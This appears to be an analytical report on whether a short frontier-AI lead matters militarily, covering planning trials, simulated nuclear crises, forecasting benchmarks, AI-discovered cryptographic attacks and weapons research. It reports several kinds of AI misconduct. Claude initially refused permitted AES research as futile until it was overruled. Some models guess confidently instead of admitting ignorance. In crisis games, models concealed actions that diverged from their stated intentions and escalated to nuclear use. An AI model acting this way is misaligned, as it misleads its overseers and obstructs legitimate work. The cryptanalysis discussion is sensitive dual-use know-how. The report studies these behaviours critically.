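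DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's suggestions were unworkable, such as using an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. The Department of War says the tools were about as accurate as people and that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

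In DASH 3, that September, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's Air Force account of the trial, reports that the best tool produced options in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

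That comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tool against typical human performance, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure.

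The winning company had also put all the data into a consistent format and adjusted every spreadsheet before its tool used them. This preparation may explain much of its success, but outsiders can't tell how much. The Air Force didn't name the companies or the models behind their tools, so the result can't show whether a frontier model was necessary, or even whether the best tool used a language model.

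Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If a tool did all 13 steps as well as the winner did this one, and its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about 67% of its plans would contain no mistakes.

In May 2026, the Air Force began testing software from different companies that together worked out what a force could do about a target, chose a weapon or other means, and added the support the mission needed. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team could complete five or six taskings in an hour, when a week earlier one had taken up to an hour. The team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had been improving the tools in response to its comments. DefenseScoop's *Air Force,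 Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no figures for the quality of the plans.

A later trial used a better design, comparing runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports no results from this trial but says future trials will move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be a much harder test because they require the judgement and anticipation that models lacked in mission analysis.

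### Simulated crises

Unlike these tests, crisis games include an opponent that adapts over many moves. The most detailed recent one is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention.

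| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of the three, had the best overall record, with 8 wins in 12 games. A player no better than its opponents would do at least that well about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that it was the strongest. The effect of deadlines looks more substantial. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it was about to run out of time. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

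Winning these games is also a poor measure of military judgement, because the rules give territory to whichever side escalates further on a turn. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model offered even a minor concession.

One game does resemble the kind of trap that Pruet and colleagues describe. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned the attack or changed its behaviour as the deadline approached. If the attack was unplanned, the game is evidence that models misjudge each other, but not that GPT-5.2 saw further ahead than Gemini.

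Payne included no open-weight model and no human players, and left comparisons between successive model generations to future work, so the study can't show whether a lead of months would help in a crisis. Testing that would take many more games, because a model's choices are unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided.

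*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) measures how often several models choose the same actions as people in simulations designed for training. Agreement with people helps predict what a model will do, but it can't show that a model plans better than people, because a better planner would sometimes have to disagree with them.

### Whether a better model would fix planning

Frontier access could give a staff a large advantage if weaker models stall on long planning, but it would help much less if data, integration and commanders' trust matter more than the model. The experiments give some support to both views, but none tests one against the other. The Air Force changed the whole tool from one team to the next, so its results can't separate the model's effect from that of the preparation around it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues changed only the model, but they tested a single stage that each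 model completed in one attempt.

The best evidence that weaker models stall in planning is indirect and comes from long simulated cyberattacks, in which frontier models have far outperformed open-weight ones. But an intruder learns quickly whether a step has worked and can correct it, while a planner may not learn for weeks that ammunition is going to the wrong port. The ability to recover from errors may therefore be less useful in planning than in hacking, at least until operations begin and reports come back.

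The evidence that data and integration matter is more direct. One algorithm change in DASH 2 would have added more than 20 percentage points to the share of valid recommendations. In mission analysis, the gap between the best model and GLM-5.3 was 6 percentage points, with the two satisfying 62% and 56% of the experts' checklist. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a force with an open-weight model and well-prepared data could easily outperform one with a frontier model and badly organised data.

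Preparing that data is slow. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the US Naval Postgraduate School, finds that the American services label and store their data in incompatible ways. Approving software for their networks also routinely takes three to six months or longer, although a January 2026 directive calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of release. An approval delay of several months could use up most of a four-to-seven-month lead if the rival can approve its own models much faster.

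Trust depends partly on the model, so it isn't a wholly separate obstacle. According to Henley, one lieutenant in DASH 3 was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools after finding that some of their output was about 80% of the way to a solution. A planner who sees a tool choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day will probably check everything it produces afterwards. Planners might trust a more reliable model sooner, but no published DASH results test this.

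For mission analysis, a current open-weight model probably gives a staff most of what a frontier model would. A frontier advantage is more plausible in long deployment schedules and constant replanning, though nobody has published a direct test of either. The advantage would be greatest where a force relies on AI for speed. Officers who need 19 minutes to draft a plan can't thoroughly review a new one every minute. Without review, the success rate of the 97% planner in the earlier example falls from 74% to 22%, while that of the 99% planner falls only from 90% to 61%.

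## Forecasting contests and tests of intelligence analysis

Military planners need strategic analysis, which means judging an adversary's intentions, capabilities and likely moves from incomplete evidence. These judgments are hard to test because the truth often comes out years later or never. Forecasting contests avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers will be known by a set date, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire before July. The contests cover only part of an analyst's job, but on that part researchers can compare models with each other and with people.

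### How a forecast is scored

Most contests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives a 70% chance that a neighbouring country will close its border within a month, the analyst scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the border closes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays open. Anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

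If the evidence justifies a probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score will on average be

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the forecaster's own error, and the second is uncertainty that nobody can remove without better evidence. When the evidence justifies 30%, even a perfect analyst will average 0.21.

The forecasting benchmark ForecastBench converts these scores to a Brier Index, which is easier to interpret. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the formula as (1 − √score) × 100, with an adjustment for how hard the questions were. Without the adjustment, a forecaster who always assigns a 66% chance to what then happens has an index of 66. Always answering 50% results in an index of 50, and perfect foresight in 100.

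### AI forecasters against experts

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which no AI had done before.

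The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with human performance from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

Dominus raises a more serious difficulty for intelligence work. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none, including the superforecasters, did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. An analyst judging whether a rival's generals are loyal has no market price to start from.

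The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the Metaculus Cup, where bots and the public answer the same questions, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

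Most of the leading bots are more than a single model. The winner of Metaculus's spring tournament ran several news searches in parallel, forecast each question several times and combined the answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. Open-weight models lag closed models by roughly the same amount. A state with a good forecasting system built around an open-weight model might therefore match a rival that simply puts questions to a frontier model, though the rival could build such a system too.

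### The gap between closed and open-weight models

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran the best direct comparison. It gave each model the same frozen collection of web pages and 2,015 yes-or-no questions, asked as of late April or May 2026.

| Model | Access | Brier score | Equivalent index | Training data ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.116 | 66 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 0.130 | 64 | January 2026 |
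| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 0.136 | 63 | Probably November 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0.137 | 63 | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.147 | 62 | Probably July 2025 |

Claude Opus 5 was therefore as accurate as someone who always gives a 66% chance to the outcome that occurs, and GLM-5.3 as accurate as someone who gives it 62%. With this many questions, the difference is far too large to be luck, but an official would have to compare many forecasts to notice it. GPT-6 Astra is far better than GLM-5.3 at hacking but scored only one point higher at forecasting, though FutureSearch ran it at a low reasoning setting.

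Some of the gap probably exists because Claude Opus 5's training data is about ten months more recent than GLM-5.3's. FutureSearch found no signs that Opus 5 had been exposed to the answers, but a model trained on the spring's news will still have a better idea of what to search for. Muse Spark did as well as GPT-6 Astra with much older training data, so newer data can't explain the whole gap.

The gap is harder to convert into months. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier analysis, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate, GLM-5.3 would be almost two years behind Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 0.014 points, so that single release brought nearly as much progress as a year at the earlier rate.

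Older results show a smaller gap. In its spring tournament, Metaculus gave dozens of models the same instructions and news service. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points and the open-weight DeepSeek 3.2 came fifth with 7.2, but the scores were uncertain enough that their order could be due to chance. DeepSeek finished behind three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and ahead of xAI's Grok 4.1.

A state can also train an open-weight model specifically to forecast. *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026) describes a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions with known outcomes. On 265 new questions, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that similar training made OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b competitive with the frontier models it was tested against. The closed models in both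 comparisons are now old, so neither result shows that specialised training would enable an open model to match Claude Opus 5.

An intelligence agency may be unusually well placed to do this because it has decades of secret assessments and knows the outcomes of many of them. It could train an open-weight model on that archive without showing the archive to anyone, but it would need the developer's cooperation to train a closed model. Nobody has published a test of how much such an archive would help.

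### Tests closer to intelligence work

Intelligence agencies seldom publish how models perform on their own material, so outsiders have to rely on tests that resemble parts of the job. The company Lightning Rod trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast military strikes. *Forecasting Geopolitical Risk with Foresight Learning* reports that the trained model scored 0.2205, compared with 0.2466 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 and 0.2580 for the untrained gpt-oss-120b (lower is better). Lightning Rod sells this kind of training and chose the test, so its model's lead over GPT-5.4 should be discounted somewhat. The poor performance of all three models is more informative. Their scores correspond to indexes of 53, 50 and 49, which means that GPT-5.4 was hardly better than a coin toss at predicting strikes and the trained model was only slightly better.

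In the mission-analysis test, both frontier and open-weight models were much worse at inferring information than at reporting it, which would be a serious weakness in an intelligence analyst. Analysts also have to revise their judgments as a crisis develops. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites an experiment called EvolveCast, in which models revised their forecasts inconsistently, and usually too little, when new evidence arrived. This fault would help an adversary preparing a surprise attack.

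An analyst can get a good average score without giving useful warning of a rare event. If a rival attacks once in 100 months, an analyst who puts the chance of attack at 1% every month gets an average Brier score of 0.0099. Another who says 10% in the quiet months and 60% just before the attack averages 0.0115, which is worse, but is the only one who gave a useful warning. FutureSearch's result has this limitation, because most of Claude Opus 5's largest wins over other models came from correctly doubting that something would happen by a deadline. That is a real skill, but it is little evidence of whether Opus 5 would recognise the rare occasion when the alarming answer is right.

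Governments also ask conditional questions, such as whether a rival will back down if they send a carrier group. They then see only the outcome of the option they chose. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the types of question for which nobody yet knows how well AI's success will hold up.

### Admitting ignorance

An analyst who doesn't know something should say so, and the most capable model isn't always the best at this. Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a less capable model overall, guessed on 4%.

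The rate doesn't account for how much each model knows, so it differs from the share of all its answers that are wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first model can answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the second 500. At the measured rates, the first would also give 177 wrong answers and the second 20. The first supplies 200 more correct facts, but one in five of its answers is false, compared with about one in 26 for the second. For a brief that someone will act on without checking, the second model may well be the better choice.

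Developers of open-weight models can change this habit quickly. *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that Moonshot cut the rate from 65% in Kimi K2.5 to 39% in Kimi K2.6, close to the 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at the time. A state without frontier access is therefore not obviously worse off in this respect. However, a model that declines to guess a missile's range may still be overconfident about whether a president is bluffing, which the test doesn't measure.

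### Answers that nobody can check

Extra attempts can make up for a weaker model in hacking, because an exploit visibly works or fails. But if a model produces fifty assessments of whether a rival is bluffing, no similar test shows which are right. Combining the assessments helps only if they don't all make the same mistake and the poor ones don't distort the result. In Wilson's results, the ten best bots were almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

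On this argument, a frontier lead ought to matter more in analysis, because without a way to check answers, the weaker side can't make up the difference with extra attempts. But the lack of a check also makes the lead hard to use. If a frontier model disagrees with the government's own analysts about a rival's intentions, the government can't tell whether the model is right this time. It knows at best that the model has been slightly more accurate on other questions, and a president would be unwise to go to war on the basis of a four-point lead on an index.

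The available evidence also limits how accurately any model can forecast. Suppose public information justifies a 30% chance of an attack. A perfect analyst would then average a Brier score of 0.21. An intercepted order might move the probability to either 5% or 95%, which would lower the best possible average to about 0.05. That improvement of 0.16 is roughly five times the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

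ForecastBench provides a real example of how much information can improve forecasts. According to Dominus, its own baseline models averaged an index of 51.5 on market questions when they couldn't see the market price and 68.1 when they could. This difference is about four times the gap between Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, though the questions were different and a price is much easier to use than raw intelligence.

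A better model may not help at all when it has no evidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the text of each question. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), not much better than the 0.216 from giving every question the same average probability, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. In FutureSearch's test, where models could search, Opus 5 clearly beat Opus 4.8. A better model therefore seems to help mostly by finding and weighing evidence, and a country with poor sources gives it less evidence to weigh. A country that intercepts far more than its analysts can read might gain a lot, but public forecasting contests can't measure how much.

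### The value of a small edge

States make thousands of small judgements for every decision about war, and a slight improvement in each can add up. Suppose a command must decide which supply convoys to escort. An attack on an unescorted convoy costs $1 million, and an escort prevents that loss but costs a fraction of $1 million. The command should send an escort whenever the chance of attack is higher than that fraction. If the fractions are spread evenly between zero and one across convoys, the average cost of wrong decisions is half the Brier score of the command's forecasts times $1 million.

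The gap of 0.031 between Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 would then be worth about $15,500 per convoy, or $155 million over 10,000 convoys. *Do Your Own Research* puts the cost of one forecast with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $0.24, so even a much more expensive model would easily pay for itself. The calculation assumes that an advantage on questions from the news carries over to convoys, which nobody has tested.

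The advantage is easiest to benefit from on routine questions like this one, but it may not last on them. The command learns within days whether each forecast was right, and so does a rival making similar forecasts about its own convoys. A few thousand such outcomes would be about as many as the small open model in *Do Your Own Research* needed to match Claude Opus 4.5.

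## Research results in codebreaking and weapons design

Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, is one of the areas where a short lead in AI is most likely to have a large effect. A way to break a cipher can be useful for years, whereas a slightly better forecast helps only until the event happens, and the codebreaker can usually prove that the method works. The public evidence on codebreaking is also unusually good, because researchers publish attacks with proofs or working code. Governments and companies have mostly published announcements about weapons research.

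### Why a broken cipher is a lasting gain

Two computers that open a secure connection first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then use that key to encrypt their messages with a faster cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The "harvest now, decrypt later" approach that Pruet and colleagues mention relies on recording that opening exchange. A spy agency that later learns how to work out the key from it can read all the recorded messages, even if the target has since switched to a safer method. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, says that adversaries are already storing encrypted information for this purpose.

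Decrypting a recording leaves no trace on the target's network, so an agency can keep its method secret for a long time. But the gain may not be exclusive, because a rival that finds the same method six months later can read its own recordings too. If a stored message loses half its value every two years, the rival's archive loses only about 16% of its value in those six months. Being first matters mainly for what an agency can do before a rival catches up, and an agency that recorded little traffic gains little from even the best model.

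The gain also depends on what kind of cryptography fails. A digital signature proves who sent a message or wrote a program. An attacker who could forge them could pass off a malicious update as genuine, which would be very useful in war, but forging signatures wouldn't reveal any old messages. Forgeries also stop working once users stop accepting that type of signature.

### Attacks that anyone can check

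Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster way to recover the secret keys of HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

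HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a grid, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the expected work for the smallest key size, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the new attack runs in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If each step took equally long, the older attack would take about 28,000 years on the same server.

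Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break because the work required grows exponentially with key size. But restoring the original strength would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the company newsletter qtonicquantum, though they had known about the attack since June.

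Anthropic has also reported attacks on weakened versions of several ciphers. Most ciphers scramble a message by repeating the same operation in rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster |
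| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs and 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical to run |

None of these attacks would let an intelligence agency read a real message. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the full versions of the three ciphers remain secure. The AES attack would also require the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ messages of the attacker's choosing. The results are evidence of what frontier models can discover, but a similar discovery would have military value only if it affected a system in use.

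These results are fairly strong evidence of that ability. The researcher on the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. If so, models crossed a threshold in codebreaking of the kind that makes frontier access valuable.

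Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK and LEA attacks were much easier to check, because anyone can pick a random key and see whether the program recovers it. Intelligence agencies care most about attacks they can run, so they can usually test an attack on their own keys before relying on it. Codebreaking is therefore closer to hacking than to strategic analysis in how easily results can be tested.

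### The lattice results of November 2026

Quantum computers large enough to break today's public-key cryptography don't exist yet, but governments have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard for such machines to solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two methods based on structured lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The regularities in these lattices make the methods efficient but might also help an attacker.

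On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found it. The proofs are in the proof-checking language Lean (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026), so a computer can confirm them without the month of human work that the AES attack took.

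The running time of the new attack is quasi-polynomial. For a structured lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, it grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. That is much slower growth than an exponential. The table compares the two, using invented constants that make them equal at *n* = 256:

| Size *n* | Quasi-polynomial, *n* to the power log₂ *n* | Exponential, 2 to the power *n*/4 |
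|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁸¹ | 2¹²⁸ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |

Doubling *n* therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. But the attack has enormous constants. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break this way. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. The two standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the speed-up for large *n* doesn't apply to them directly.

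CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether this will make the standards any easier to break. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. NIST (2026) says it "remains confident" in its standards after assessing the results. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems that would run on ordinary computers. Its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker fewer regularities to exploit.

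So far, the discovery has helped defenders in practice. Anthropic gave the panel two weeks' notice, and designers can now plan for larger safety margins or different mathematics. A government that had made the discovery secretly would have gained no immediate advantage, because it would still need a huge quantum computer and a much better version of the attack.

### Unpublished discoveries about cryptography in use

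On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told the operators of the country's most sensitive classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

British officials confirmed the next day that this had nothing to do with the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. He said Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it were for the NSA.

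The companies answered that question themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two firms had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Much else remains secret:

| Question | Public answer by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Which models did they use? | Unreleased ones, which the companies haven't named |
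| How much did people contribute? | Not stated |
| Which algorithms are weaker? | Not stated, except that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |
| How much weaker are they? | Not stated |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not stated |
| When did the companies find the weaknesses? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about the missing details. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer may be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. Schneier says a reliable source told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers often call a method broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be, so this wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone can read the traffic P-256 protects.

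Some evidence suggests that the weakness is only partial. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA, another older public-key method, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade. That would be strange advice if RSA were completely broken. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security". An attack would therefore probably need a state's computing power or expertise, if anyone can carry one out yet. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that the weaknesses may affect only the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithms.

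The discoveries will be the best example so far of a military benefit from frontier AI if a state can turn them into a working attack on key agreement. They came from models that no customer could use, and the US government learned of the discoveries before its rivals did. But there is no public evidence that anyone has used them to decrypt anything. Two companies also made separate discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a third developer could make one too.

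The public warning also reduces what an attacker can collect. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years early, but governments are slower. If the weaknesses became usable now, a ministry that waited until the British deadline at the end of 2030 to switch its most important systems would expose another four years of traffic. Military radios and satellites with built-in cryptography could take even longer to switch.

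It's also unclear how much the models added to what spy agencies already knew. Soghoian points out that the NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that outsiders can't tell whether it had already found these weaknesses and kept them secret. If it had, the models gave it no new ability to read messages, and the companies' disclosure may have taken away one it already had. A state with few cryptanalysts would have much more to gain from the same model.

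### Whether open-weight models can do the same

No developer or researcher has publicly shown an open-weight model independently reproducing the HAWK attack or making a discovery comparable to the unpublished ones. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), the closest comparison, tested four closed models and the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 191 tasks based on real cryptographic designs. The models solved a large majority of the easier tasks, and their failures on those tasks came more often from errors in writing the attack than from misunderstanding the weakness.

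Models made some new discoveries on the harder tasks. Claude Mythos 5 recovered the key of the KINDI scheme and exposed an error in its published security proof. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found the same complete attack on the SpoC scheme. The paper's main examples of new attacks all came from closed models, which is some evidence of a frontier advantage. But by August, GLM-5.3 was already better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so the comparison is out of date for open-weight models.

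TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that an internal model at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, helped find attacks on experimental cryptographic schemes. MiniMax published them on 23 November, about four months after Anthropic published the HAWK attack and at least five months after Anthropic began sharing it privately, if it did so before late June. The delay is similar to the lag in hacking, but MiniMax's attacks were on different schemes, which may have been easier to break. Because MiniMax used an internal model, the result is better evidence of what a Chinese developer can do than of what a state could do with downloaded weights.

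Open-weight models might make up for a lower chance of success with repeated attempts, as in hacking, unless that chance is practically zero. Suppose an open-weight model had a 5% chance of finding an attack like the one on HAWK in a single project, at half of Anthropic's cost. A state would need 45 independent projects for a 90% chance of success, at a total cost of about $2.3 million. Any serious intelligence agency could afford that. Luck seems to play a part, since one of the AI agents in the HAWK project rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

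Knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find. Claude at first refused to work on AES on the grounds that improvement was impossible, and the researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. Any rival can now learn from the December statements that some widely used cryptography has a mathematical weakness, and Valsorda's reading of the NSA's guidance narrows the search. Followers may therefore rediscover the weaknesses after a shorter lag than usual, even though the companies have withheld their methods.

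### What is known about AI in weapons research

Codebreaking needs only ideas, data and computing, while weapons research also needs materials, test sites and factories. Most results of weapons research are secret. Announcements usually cover who has access to a model and what officials hope to achieve with it, but rarely include measurements of how much it helped.

The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy, whose laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, to link its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. Much of the work is civilian, but some concerns the nuclear stockpile and materials for defence. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. That would require growth of about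 7% a year, so a rival six months behind on the same path would be only about 3.5% less productive.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, installed one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, after OpenAI announced the plan in January 2025. The model was meant for researchers there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Running a model inside a secure laboratory keeps secrets off the company's servers, but the laboratory has to replace the model regularly. The best closed models of early 2025 are well behind today's open-weight ones, so a laboratory that kept one for two years would lose its frontier advantage completely.

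Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 staff in July 2025, for work such as analysing data and developing hypotheses. The Open Arsenal project in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to turn technical intelligence about foreign equipment into new weapons in hours instead of years. Hours might be enough to write new software for an existing weapon, but not to build and test a new one.

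Chinese institutions have reported similar uses of open-weight models. In May 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that Wang Yongqing, a leading fighter designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, had a team using DeepSeek in aircraft research, partly to take over tedious screening work. Later that year, Reuters reported on a DeepSeek-based system at Xi'an Technological University that, according to the university, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This system is for planning rather than weapons design, and the figures don't measure the quality of its assessments.

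| Programme | Task | Model | Speed-up in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Science, energy and national security research | Many, general and specialised | None measured; the goal is to double productivity in ten years |
| Los Alamos | Scientific and nuclear security research | OpenAI reasoning model | None |
| Livermore | General research | Claude | None |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons | Not named | None measured; the goal is hours instead of years |
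| Shenyang | Fighter aircraft research | DeepSeek | None |

These announcements show that governments consider AI useful for weapons research. None compares a frontier model with an open-weight model on the same job, so they can't show that a frontier model is necessary. If anything, the Shenyang example suggests that a major aircraft designer found an open-weight model good enough to use.

### How testing and manufacture limit the gain

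A weapons programme has to design something, test it, obtain materials and manufacture it. If design takes a share *s* of the time and AI makes design *k* times faster, the programme takes the following fraction of its original time:

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

If design is 30% of a programme and AI makes it ten times faster, the result is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73. The programme becomes 27% shorter. Even instant design could shorten it by only 30%. For a programme that would otherwise take ten years:

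| Speed-up of design | Length of programme |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| 2 times | 8.5 years |
| 5 times | 7.6 years |
| 10 times | 7.3 years |
| 100 times | About 7 years |

If a frontier model made design ten times faster and an open-weight model made it five times faster, the state with the frontier model would finish less than four months earlier, after more than seven years of work. An ordinary factory delay could easily cancel that lead. The open-weight model would save almost 90% as much time as the frontier model.

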